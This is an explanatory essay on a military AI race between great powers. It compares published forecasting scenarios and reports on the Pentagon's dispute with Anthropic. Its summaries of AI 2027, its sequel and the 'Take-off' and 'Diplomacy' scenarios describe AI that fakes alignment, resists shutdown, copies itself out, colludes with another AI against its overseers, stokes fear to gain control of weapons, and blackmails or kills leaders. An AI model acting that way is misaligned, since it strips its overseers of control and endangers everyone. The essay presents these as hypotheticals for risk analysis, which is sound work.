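# Fast AI takeoff under military control and great-power rivalry

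## What the scenario is and the terms it depends on

The military race scenario is a possible future in which artificial intelligence improves very quickly, does what military and political leaders want, and is used in a contest between great powers that overrides other social aims. Writers on the subject usually have the United States and China in mind. The catastrophe comes from how people use AI under the pressure of this rivalry, and it can happen even if the AI always obeys them.

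In one possible version of the scenario, a government puts its country's leading AI laboratory under the defence ministry. In March the laboratory's AI systems do research about as well as its human engineers. The systems take over most of the work of improving themselves, and by December they are far better than any human at weapons design, codebreaking and military planning. They follow orders, and the ministry tells them to find a rival country's missile submarines. The rival government learns part of this from its spies, guesses the rest, and cuts months of safety testing from its own AI programme. Its generals point out that an attack on the first country's data centres might work this winter but will probably be hopeless by next winter. Both countries divert electricity, money and engineers to the contest and start to treat domestic critics as a security problem.

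### Three conditions

This scenario requires three conditions to hold at once. First, takeoff is fast, meaning AI passes quickly from roughly human level to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Second, the AI's principals, the people or bodies whose instructions it follows, are military. Third, rivalry between states overrides other social aims, such as safety, prosperity and civil liberty.

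Each of these can be true without the others. A commercial developer's research system could pass from human level to superintelligence in six months while the company sells the results to hospitals and engineering firms and takes no orders from a defence ministry. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) allows for such a case, because its category of "centralized" development covers a breakthrough that stays inside one laboratory, whether a company or a government runs it. The specialists surveyed for the paper rated a company, non-profit or university somewhat more likely than a national government to develop advanced AI first, with average likelihood scores of 70 and 60 out of 100.

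Obedient military AI does not require a fast takeoff either. An army could run software that faithfully sorts satellite images and routes supplies while AI in general improves over decades, which would give rivals time to copy each advance and parliaments time to legislate. Great-power rivalry does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. The Cold War was an intense rivalry without it, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

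The future also looks different if only two of the three conditions hold. If AI is fast and obedient but there is no serious rival, one government gains enormous power over everyone else without a race. If AI is obedient and rivalry is fierce but the pace is slow, the result looks much like earlier arms races, with time for spying, treaties and second thoughts. If AI is fast and rivalry is fierce but the AI is not obedient, the result is the familiar scenario in which humans lose control of it.

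The conditions are separable, but they may still be related. Kilian and colleagues looked for survey items whose ratings rose and fell together, and found a tight group that included a fast takeoff, an arms race, weak international governance and declining cooperation on safety. The group also included AI that seeks influence for itself, which is close to the opposite of obedience. Because the grouping is based on ratings, it is evidence about expert intuition more than about the world. Still, it suggests a difficulty for the scenario, since specialists worry most about AI pursuing its own power in the same circumstances that produce a race.

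### Speed and decisive advantage

The usual terms for takeoff speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's online reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes them. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Kilian and colleagues use nearly the same classes, but divide moderate takeoffs into those that happen faster than people anticipated and those that states and firms foresee and pursue for advantage.

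Here, a "fast" takeoff means one that takes anywhere from days to about a year, which includes the short end of Bostrom's "moderate" class. Bostrom's own "fast" class is too narrow for the military race scenario because it doesn't cover every takeoff that is too quick for institutions to react to. A legislature that passes one budget a year, or diplomats who need several years to negotiate an arms treaty, will be about as helpless against a takeoff of eight months as against one of eight days. The difference still matters militarily, because a rival can notice an eight-month takeoff and attack, but probably can't do so in eight days. A takeoff that quick might therefore lead to domination without a war.

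The reason to expect such speed is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier to reach. In 2014, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, but Grace did not think his argument held. Grace considered the move from quick progress around human level to explosive growth the argument's most contestable step. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages are arguably visible already, since so much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents, but they gave weight to sceptics who expect procurement, production and everyday practice to limit the pace.

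Speed matters militarily because it might produce what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In the thread under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers discussed whether the United States had such an advantage in the years after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Joshua Fox suggested that it could have bombed Soviet cities, rebuilt its small stockpile while the Soviet Union was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. A third thought that a government facing even odds of supremacy or destruction would decline the bet. A monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence may not have been enough for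 a decisive advantage, and a state that has such an advantage may not use it.

The requirement is even harder to meet against a nuclear-armed rival, because the leader would have to be able to prevent retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is confident that superintelligence would make this possible. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he claims that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. So far neither side can show the other wrong, because the technology does not exist. Rendall and colleagues add that a mistaken fear of a first strike could be enough to make states quick to attack in a crisis.

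### Obedience to whom

The scenario requires a kind of obedience that researchers call intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a widely used definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He meant this as a statement about motives, and compared the AI to a human assistant who buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them. She is aligned with him even if he prefers oranges, because she is mistaken about his wishes rather than pursuing her own. Better information would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned.

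If the employer is a general, the AI can be perfectly aligned with him and still misread an order, or fail to see that the enemy will mistake a strike on a radar station for the start of a nuclear attack. More importantly, the definition covers only what the general wants. Christiano deliberately set aside the question of which aims are right, so an intent-aligned system would try to help a general who wanted to starve a city into surrender.

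Aligning an AI with humanity's interests is a separate and much larger demand than aligning it with the people who give it orders, and the two are easy to confuse. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described an aligned system as one that tries to do what "we" want, and his stock example of misalignment was a system working at cross purposes to humanity. That "we" is harmless in most discussions, but in a military race it hides the problem that the people giving the orders are a small part of humanity and may want things that are terrible for the rest.

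Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a fully aligned AGI pursues the goals of the humans who control it, so if those goals are thoughtless or malicious, it works towards bad outcomes with superhuman skill. (They use "AGI" for a system superior to humans in virtually all cognitive abilities, which is nearer to superintelligence as defined above.) They doubt that anyone can be trusted with that much power. Rendall and colleagues think states and their leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests, so there is little reason to hope that governments will ask for the larger kind of alignment.

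Christiano's definition of intent alignment also refers to a single operator, so it does not by itself determine whose wishes a state's AI system should follow when a president, a chief of staff and a legislature disagree.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 to describe a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

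In a simple example, neither of two states, A and B, wants to attack the other. After a run of cyberattacks, A trains a powerful AI to find weak points in its own power grid, but the same AI could also find them in B's. B's government cannot see inside A's data centres, and even if it could, inspecting the software would not show what A intends to do with it next year. So B builds a larger system. A sees that B has doubled its computing power for no reason A finds convincing, and concludes that it was right to worry. The two states have spent a great deal of money and are in more danger than before.

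The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that current methods of assessing its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Whether AI favours the attacker is still disputed.

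The scenario's rivalry condition requires leaders who put winning above nearly everything else. A security dilemma alone does not meet it, because states can fear each other and still trade, sign treaties and spend most of their money on domestic programs such as pensions. It is doubtful that leaders in Washington and Beijing have such priorities yet. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also find that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd if it were racing. They warn that if enough Americans insist that a race is on, China may feel compelled to join it.

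### Two neighbouring subjects

The military race scenario concerns AI that does the thinking of a general staff and the research of a weapons laboratory. Most writing on military AI deals with less capable systems. Scholars of international relations have concentrated on "narrow" AI, which works only in a specific domain, and Kilian and colleagues observed in 2022 that much national-security work centred on lethal autonomous weapons and on questions of trust, misuse and accident. A drone that picks out and destroys a tank without a human decision raises serious legal and moral questions, but it doesn't design its own successor, and a rival without one can buy or copy it. The two subjects overlap in a crisis, where faster military AI of any kind leaves leaders less time to decide and might tempt some of them to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

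The other closely related scenario is one in which AI escapes human control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish a takeover catastrophe, in which a misaligned system (one with goals its designers did not intend) seizes power, from a misuse catastrophe, in which people use an aligned system to subjugate others. Nobody can build a dictatorship with an AI that ignores instructions, so deliberate misuse requires at least enough alignment for the task. The military race scenario is mainly one of misuse, but it doesn't fit that category entirely, because two governments with obedient AI could end up in a ruinous war out of mutual fear, without either planning to subjugate anyone.

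### The chain of causes

Put in order, the scenario is a chain of six links:

1. A government gains control of the most capable AI in its country.
2. That AI does what its military and political principals want.
3. A fast takeoff widens a small lead until a decisive strategic advantage comes within reach, or until rivals believe that it has.
4. The competitors cut back on safety, because months spent on testing are months lost.
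5. The side that is falling behind comes under pressure to strike first, by sabotage or by preventive war, which is war begun now because a state expects to be much weaker later.
6. Governments reorder society around the contest, perhaps so durably that later generations cannot undo it, an outcome known as lock-in.

The order is only approximate. Governments may reorganise their economies and silence critics long before anyone considers an attack. A state may also attack because its intelligence reports have led it to believe, wrongly, that a rival is ahead, so the pressure towards war could persist even if superintelligence turns out to be less of a weapon than Aschenbrenner supposes.

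The military race scenario assumes that governments cut safety work and that their AI still obeys them, but the first assumption undermines the second. A government that tests its AI less knows less about whether it is really following orders. If the haste goes far enough, governments lose control of their own systems and the catastrophe becomes one of misaligned AI. The scenario therefore requires enough haste to frighten a rival into desperate measures, but not so much that the AI stops obeying.

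## How published forecasts and scenario studies picture it

Since 2022, several groups have described futures that resemble the military race scenario. Some are stories with specific dates, invented companies and unnamed presidents, while others are outlines with risk ratings. Nearly all combine rapid AI progress with great-power rivalry. They differ mostly on whether the AI obeys the people who think they control it.

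### "Emergence"

Kilian and colleagues, who worked at the US National Intelligence University, described four possible futures and called the most dangerous one "Emergence". In it, governments label AI a national strategic asset, which intensifies an economic and geopolitical arms race. Research moves out of public view into a few large companies and secret government programmes. As it advances, some of the companies start working with the government and the military, and the state nationalises others. Existing machine-learning methods keep improving in jumps until a new technique makes far better use of the computing power already available. The AI then goes from about human level to superintelligence in days or less. The breakthrough happens before 2042 in a non-Western state, probably in East or South Asia.

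"Emergence" depicts a fast takeoff amid great-power rivalry, with at least some of the AI under military control. It doesn't assume that the AI will obey, so the government that wins the race may be unable to control what it has built. The scenario's main safety concerns are system failures, AI that gathers power and resources for itself, and models that have secretly learned a different goal from the one their developers intended.

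This story came from general morphological analysis, a method that breaks a hard-to-measure problem into parts and studies how the parts combine. The study divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as takeoff speed, race dynamics and the region where advanced AI first appears. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, 47 in all. The conditions for race dynamics, for example, include "arms race" and "cooperation". Picking one condition from each dimension gives a possible future, and there are more than 15 million combinations.

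Kilian and colleagues then asked people to rate each condition separately, once for how likely it was and once for how much it would affect society and security. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, and suspected that the impact questions called for more speculation than many experts were comfortable with. They averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions and removed the redundant and inconsistent pairs, which left 1,120. A clustering algorithm sorted pairs with similar scores into four groups, and the researchers wrote a story around each group. A condition therefore ended up in "Emergence" largely because of its scores, and nobody had to judge whether it would lead to the other conditions there.

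Respondents gave a fast takeoff the highest impact score, 88 out of 100, but only 45 for likelihood. An arms race scored 86 for impact and 67 for likelihood, and AI that seeks influence scored 84 and 65. Respondents thought it less likely, at 38, that a single laboratory or government programme would keep the breakthrough to itself. Overall, the study rated "Emergence" as somewhat unlikely, with a very high impact.

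These scores are useful for ranking worries, but they aren't probabilities, even though the paper sometimes calls them percentages. The four takeoff speeds are meant to be alternatives, yet their likelihood scores add up to 188. Averaging the scores for a fast takeoff and an arms race gives 56, which is higher than the 45 for a fast takeoff alone, but two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. If the scores were probabilities and the two events were independent, the figure for both would be about 30.

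The survey also included a slower "moderate competitive" takeoff, which governments and companies foresee and pursue for advantage, including in the lead-up to a war. It lasts from many months to less than a decade, and the survey describes the militarisation of technology as a core part of it. Respondents gave it 55 for likelihood and 50 for impact. A competitive takeoff of ten months would be fast enough for the military race scenario, so respondents probably found the necessary speed more plausible than their 45 for a takeoff of minutes to days suggests. But they did not rate the fast end of the competitive range separately.

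One condition in the survey comes close to assuming that AI is obedient. It describes a world in which alignment is "under control" and the main danger is misuse, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and constant surveillance by governments and criminals. It scored 62 for likelihood and 71 for impact, while a world in which AI failures are the main danger scored 74 and 68. Respondents took obedient but harmful AI nearly as seriously as failing AI. Some of them were recruited through AI alignment forums and conferences on existential risk, where people are probably more worried than most about AI that disobeys.

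### War before the takeoff is complete

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) offers five scenarios, each with two endings, arranged by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells them in full. Two of the scenarios each include part of the military race scenario. "Arms Race" has military control of AI but stops short of superintelligence, while "Take-off" reaches superintelligence under the control of private companies.

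"Arms Race" begins in 2025 with American officials and AI executives saying that the United States must beat China, whatever it takes. In the second half of 2026 FrontierAI, a fictional American company, shows the National Security Council a model that has independently found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In response, the president starts a secret project, known to only 200 people, with the three leading American laboratories. It runs in government-owned data centres with no connection to the outside world. China finds out quickly, merges its AI companies into a consortium with the government, and waits for the best moment to steal the American models.

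China steals the models in 2027 with the help of an insider. By June it has caught up, but it struggles to run them on its own chips and soon falls behind again. In February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI site and sets its work back a month. Chinese leaders see projections that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029. They fear that better missile defences, cyberattacks and drone swarms could then make their nuclear weapons useless. In July the Chinese president proposes that both countries pause military AI development, and links the offer to what China will do about Taiwan. The United States refuses because neither side could check whether the other was complying.

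In the first ending, "Hot War", Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Both sides have automated most of their command structures, so retaliatory strikes begin within seconds, with hardly any human oversight. Drones sink aircraft carriers within hours. As the war turns against him, the Chinese president orders strikes on American data centres that the US military depends on, and several succeed. The story ends with the United States warning that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

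In "Multipolar World", China blockades Taiwan and threatens to use nuclear weapons. The United States backs down enough that both countries pause some military AI programmes. Foreign auditors move into data centres and chip factories, but each government suspects the other of hiding computers underground. Governments also heavily restrict commercial AI because ordinary use has become hard to distinguish from secret training. The United States, China and the European Union end up as three wary blocs, hoping that tamper-proof chips will arrive before the next crisis escalates out of control.

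"Arms Race" fully meets the rivalry and military-control conditions. As far as the story shows, the AI systems do what commanders want, and the automated retaliation results from how commanders chose to use them. The scenario only half meets the takeoff condition, because nobody has superintelligence when the war begins. The war is preventive: China acts because it expects the United States to have superintelligence soon, and it would have the same motive if the projections were wrong.

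The Centre's other scenarios suggest that the race depends heavily on such expectations. In "The Plateau", progress stalls, defence analysts conclude that AI won't provide a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race largely fades by late 2026, even though the trade war continues. In "Big AI", useful but imperfect AI transforms office work, and Beijing invests heavily without starting a full arms race because the systems aren't militarily decisive. Özcan and colleagues chose these reactions themselves, so the scenarios aren't evidence of how governments would behave. In their reasoning, hostility between the two countries leads to a race only if leaders also believe that AI will decide who wins.

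In another scenario, "Diplomacy", an AI system copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000. The scare leads the United States and China to cooperate, and they limit the release of powerful models. But in the ending called "Unstable Pause", secret military work continues, and in 2031 both governments allow a year of supervised AI research. They describe it as a way to build confidence, while their generals treat it as a sprint for scientific advantage.

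### A takeoff run by companies

In "Take-off", Washington and Beijing support their leading AI companies with subsidies, classified data and priority access to chips, but let the companies run the work. FrontierAI and its Chinese rival, UnboundAI, use AI to automate their own research. FrontierAI claims to have reached AGI at the end of 2027, and about a year later UnboundAI releases systems that "Take-off" calls superintelligent. That interval is near the upper limit for a fast takeoff.

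The rivalry pushes safety work aside because neither government will accept a delay that might give the other a six-month lead. But military officers are not in charge. American officials sit on company boards and the National Security Agency vets staff, yet by 2028 the president worries about how much power FrontierAI has built up, and he has to offer its chief executive contracts and looser rules to get the company to release its best model.

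The two endings depend on the AI systems' actual goals. In "The Cognitive Revolution", the systems mostly act in line with human welfare, and people become rich, healthy and less and less able to steer events. In "Loss of Control", most of the systems have only been pretending to be aligned. In 2032 they assassinate or blackmail political and business leaders, then build a single successor whose goals are a compromise between their own. By 2196 about 220 million people remain, living in comfortable enclaves that they are not allowed to leave. The great-power race matters in both endings mainly because it left little time to find out what goals the companies' systems had.

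### AI 2027 and its sequel

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. The Chinese government brings its AI researchers together in 2026, and early in 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is pursuing its own goals, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only months behind.

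In the "Race" ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a more powerful successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the successor's advice is so good that the government comes to rely on it, including in military matters. The United States and China each build robot factories and new weapons, and each cites the other's build-up as the reason. Their AI systems eventually negotiate a peace treaty that actually serves the systems. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

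In the "Slowdown" ending, the committee votes differently, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains new systems whose reasoning people can read. It keeps its lead because the government gives it the computing power of other American AI companies. In 2028 it has a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's best AI is misaligned and makes a secret deal with the American system to betray the Chinese leadership. A coup removes the Communist Party from power, and a world government led by the United States follows.

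"Slowdown" comes closer than "Race" to meeting the three conditions, because its takeoff is fast, the rivalry with China shapes nearly every decision, and the American AI obeys a body that includes senior officials. The scenario is not presented as a catastrophe, but it leaves a small committee with more power than any government has ever had, and everyone else has to hope its members use that power well.

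The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions. Three American companies are within a month of each other instead of one being far ahead, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. It secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then allies with China's own misaligned AI. When the US president orders Agent-4 shut down and transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor, Elaris Labs, Agent-4 publishes itself online. It offers the leaders of several dozen countries protection from American domination.

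More than a dozen governments accept, including those of Russia, Iran, India and Brazil. Many of the countries using Agent-4 let it choose targets for drones and cruise missiles. In December 2027 Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The leading AI systems then make a bargain that divides outer space between them, with a quarter going to the United States and its allies. Elaris's model, Elara-3, is loyal to the United States and tells the White House about the deal, but most other governments know only that they are signing an arms-control treaty. An AI that the three systems design together enforces the treaty, and the United States ends up leading a world government.

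To an outside observer, much of the sequel would look like the military race scenario. Governments fear American supremacy, adopt military AI in a hurry, attack a data centre and threaten nuclear war. But in the sequel, Agent-4 has been encouraging these fears, because frightened leaders are more willing to give it control of their weapons. The fears are also well founded, since the United States is close to a decisive advantage. An ordinary intelligence agency might find it very hard to tell whether misaligned AI had inflamed the rivalry or people had created it without AI's help.

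### A national project

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, describe four broad paths instead of telling a dated story. Under "Light-Touch", private companies continue with little government involvement. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other down by threatening to disrupt one another's AI projects. "Off Switch and Halt", which Barnett and Scher prefer, involves building the ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually using it. The path closest to the military race scenario is the "US National Project", in which the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of AI development worldwide.

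Barnett and Scher based the National Project on proposals by Aschenbrenner, who thinks superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power, and by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. For the project to succeed, they write, the United States would need to stay ahead, get past any technical limits, keep advanced AI away from terrorists and avoid war. It would also need to avoid building misaligned systems, turn better AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else, and prevent anyone at home from using the project to seize power. They consider some of these tasks so difficult that attempting the project would be unacceptably dangerous.

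On a scale of low, middle and high, they rate the project's risks of war, harmful lock-in and loss of control as high, and its risk of misuse as low. Misuse here mainly means use by terrorists and other rogue actors, who would find it harder to get hold of AI that a government keeps locked up. If the US government used an obedient superintelligence to subjugate other countries, they would count the harm under war or lock-in rather than misuse. They rate both of these risks as middle under Light-Touch, so in their view government control of AI replaces some dangers from private actors with dangers from states.

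These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they cover different ways one project could fail. If the AI escapes control, the government can't use it to lock in its own rule. Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so they would expect most attempts at a National Project to end that way before the government could use the AI to entrench itself.

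### The versions side by side

| Version | Takeoff speed | Who controls the AI | Does it obey? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Emergence", Kilian and colleagues | Days or less | A few companies and state programmes, with military involvement | Doubtful; power-seeking is a main risk | Left open |
| "Arms Race", Özcan and colleagues | Rapid progress; superintelligence expected but not reached | Secret state projects in both countries | Yes, as far as the story goes | War on the edge of nuclear use, or an uneasy truce between three blocs |
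| "Take-off", Özcan and colleagues | About a year | Companies with state backing | Mostly in one ending; only in appearance in the other | Abundance with little human control, or AI takeover |
| *AI 2027*, "Race" | Under a year | OpenBrain and a joint committee with government | No | AI kills almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, "Slowdown" | About a year | The same committee | The American AI does; the Chinese AI doesn't | World government led by the United States |
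| Competing AIs, AI Futures Project | Fast, then interrupted by a treaty | Companies under growing government control; many states adopt Agent-4 | Elara-3 does; Agent-4 and the Chinese AI don't | AI systems divide space; the United States leads on Earth |
| "US National Project", Barnett and Scher | Not specified | The US government | Only if the project avoids misalignment | American dominance if it works; war, lock-in or loss of control if it fails |

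None of the stories that give dates follows the military race scenario all the way to catastrophe. That would require a finished takeoff, obedient military AI on every side that matters, and a disaster caused by the rivalry. "Arms Race" has the obedient AI and the disaster but stops before superintelligence. The "Race" ending has the fast takeoff and the disaster, but its AI is disloyal. "Slowdown" has the fast takeoff and, on the winning side, obedient AI, but it ends without a great-power war.

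One explanation is that a fast takeoff is unlikely to produce an obedient superintelligence. Writers who imagine a hurried race tend to conclude that nobody would have time to make the AI obedient. Another is that many of these writers came to the subject because they worried about misaligned AI, so they had less reason to work out in detail what a loyal superintelligence would do for a military. We can't tell from the scenarios alone which explanation is better.

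### What the scenarios are worth as evidence

*AI 2027* makes predictions specific enough to check against events. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, graded the predictions for 2025 in early 2026. It found that the measurable ones had come true at very roughly 65 per cent of the pace in the story, while most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. If AI kept to that pace, the 33 months from publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51, and the events of late 2027 would happen around mid-2029. The project has also said that 2027 was the single most likely year in its forecasts at the time, rather than the median, so it already thought a later date more likely than not.

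A later start does not make the takeoff slower. The AI Futures Project argues that most events in its sequel would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how quickly AI improves once it can do research than on when it reaches that point. The 2025 results provide little evidence about that speed, because even in the story humans were still doing most of the research that year.

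Scenarios are better at testing whether a sequence of events makes sense. In "Arms Race", for instance, China's offer of a pause fails because nobody can verify it, so a government that expects to want a pause in 2028 has a reason to work on verification now. The Centre for Future Generations recommends that policymakers use scenarios this way, testing a policy against several futures to see where it fails. It describes the numbers in its own study as directional rather than precise predictions. Branching scenarios can also isolate a single decision. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same history up to one committee vote, so readers can easily see how much the authors think depends on that vote.

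These scenarios are much worse at showing how likely any of this is. Every added detail, such as a date or an Iranian drone strike, makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true exactly as written. Authors also choose between plausible branches for practical reasons. The sequel follows the branch in which the treaty holds, largely because that one was easier to work out, though its author also thought it plausible that the treaty would collapse into a world war. He had tried other endings and was surprised to finish so close to "Slowdown". He could not tell whether this reflected something real about the world or a lack of imagination.

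These stories share contributors. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland helped shape the sequel and advised on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, though the Centre notes that its advisers don't necessarily endorse them. Chinese agents steal the leading American model in "Arms Race", *AI 2027* and the sequel, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three unconnected groups had each come up with the theft.

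## How governments bring AI development under national security

Governments can use both mild and forceful measures to control AI development. They can buy a company's products, allow it to work with classified information, restrict its exports or set security rules for it. If those measures aren't enough, they can compel the company to cooperate, start their own project or take the company over. In the published scenarios, a government usually takes control in one dramatic step, such as the secret presidential project in "Arms Race". The US government has relied mostly on the milder measures, and its dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested how much control they provide.

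### Contracts and classified access

A contract lets a government use an AI system that it could not easily build itself. The company earns money but takes on a customer that may object to its usage rules. In July 2025, four American AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

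Classified access lets officials use a company's models on intelligence reports and war plans. The company can see much less of what its customers do with the models once they run on secret networks. Anthropic says that in June 2024 it became the first company to put its most advanced models on classified networks. Its model Claude later became part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the defence contractor Palantir operates. US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which draws on reporting by Al Jazeera.

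That same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy. He wanted the military to be using new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he wanted contracts to permit "any lawful use". He also argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

Under such a clause, a company no longer decides which uses of its models are acceptable. There is a good democratic argument for this, since elected governments ordinarily decide how an army fights, and a commander doesn't want to consult a supplier's terms of service during a battle. But the argument is weaker where the law has gaps. If legislators have not yet decided how far the government may use AI to watch its own citizens, any such surveillance that existing law doesn't forbid counts as "lawful".

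### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic would not accept the clause without exceptions. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, citing the New York Times, reports that the company began with 25 pages of restrictions and eventually cut them to two. It would not let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which operate without human control. Anthropic said today's models were too unreliable for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

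On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also said that no military contractor or supplier could do any business with Anthropic.

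Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened Anthropic much more than losing the contract did. Harris and Cho note that Anthropic was then earning revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion, so the full $200 million would have been less than 2 per cent of a year's revenue. But many large companies sell something to the US military, and Hegseth was asking all of them to choose between the military and Anthropic. Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed that figure.

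Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one designation in August, along with the order to contractors. She found that the Pentagon had punished the company for speaking publicly, which she called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems and supply chain.

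The appeals court's reasoning could affect other AI companies. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a real operation could cost lives. Unlike the dissenting judge, they did not require any sign that Anthropic meant harm.

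The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Nearly every AI developer trains and updates its own models, so if the ruling stands, any developer that also insists on limits may face the same treatment.

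Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed in support of the company, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards, and that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump took the Pentagon's side. The administration filed its opposition to a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three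 major panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

The government has struggled to stop using Anthropic's products. In July the Air Force told large contractors to remove them from weapons and control systems by 1 September, but about a month later it said they didn't have to do so immediately. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". But people familiar with the matter said staff had been using Claude as recently as the previous week, including in military operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play".

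The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, has continued testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Hindustan Times reports that the agency uses it on American military networks and also looks for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed official compared giving it up to unilateral disarmament. Anthropic offered a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted cybersecurity teams across the US public sector on 1 December, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

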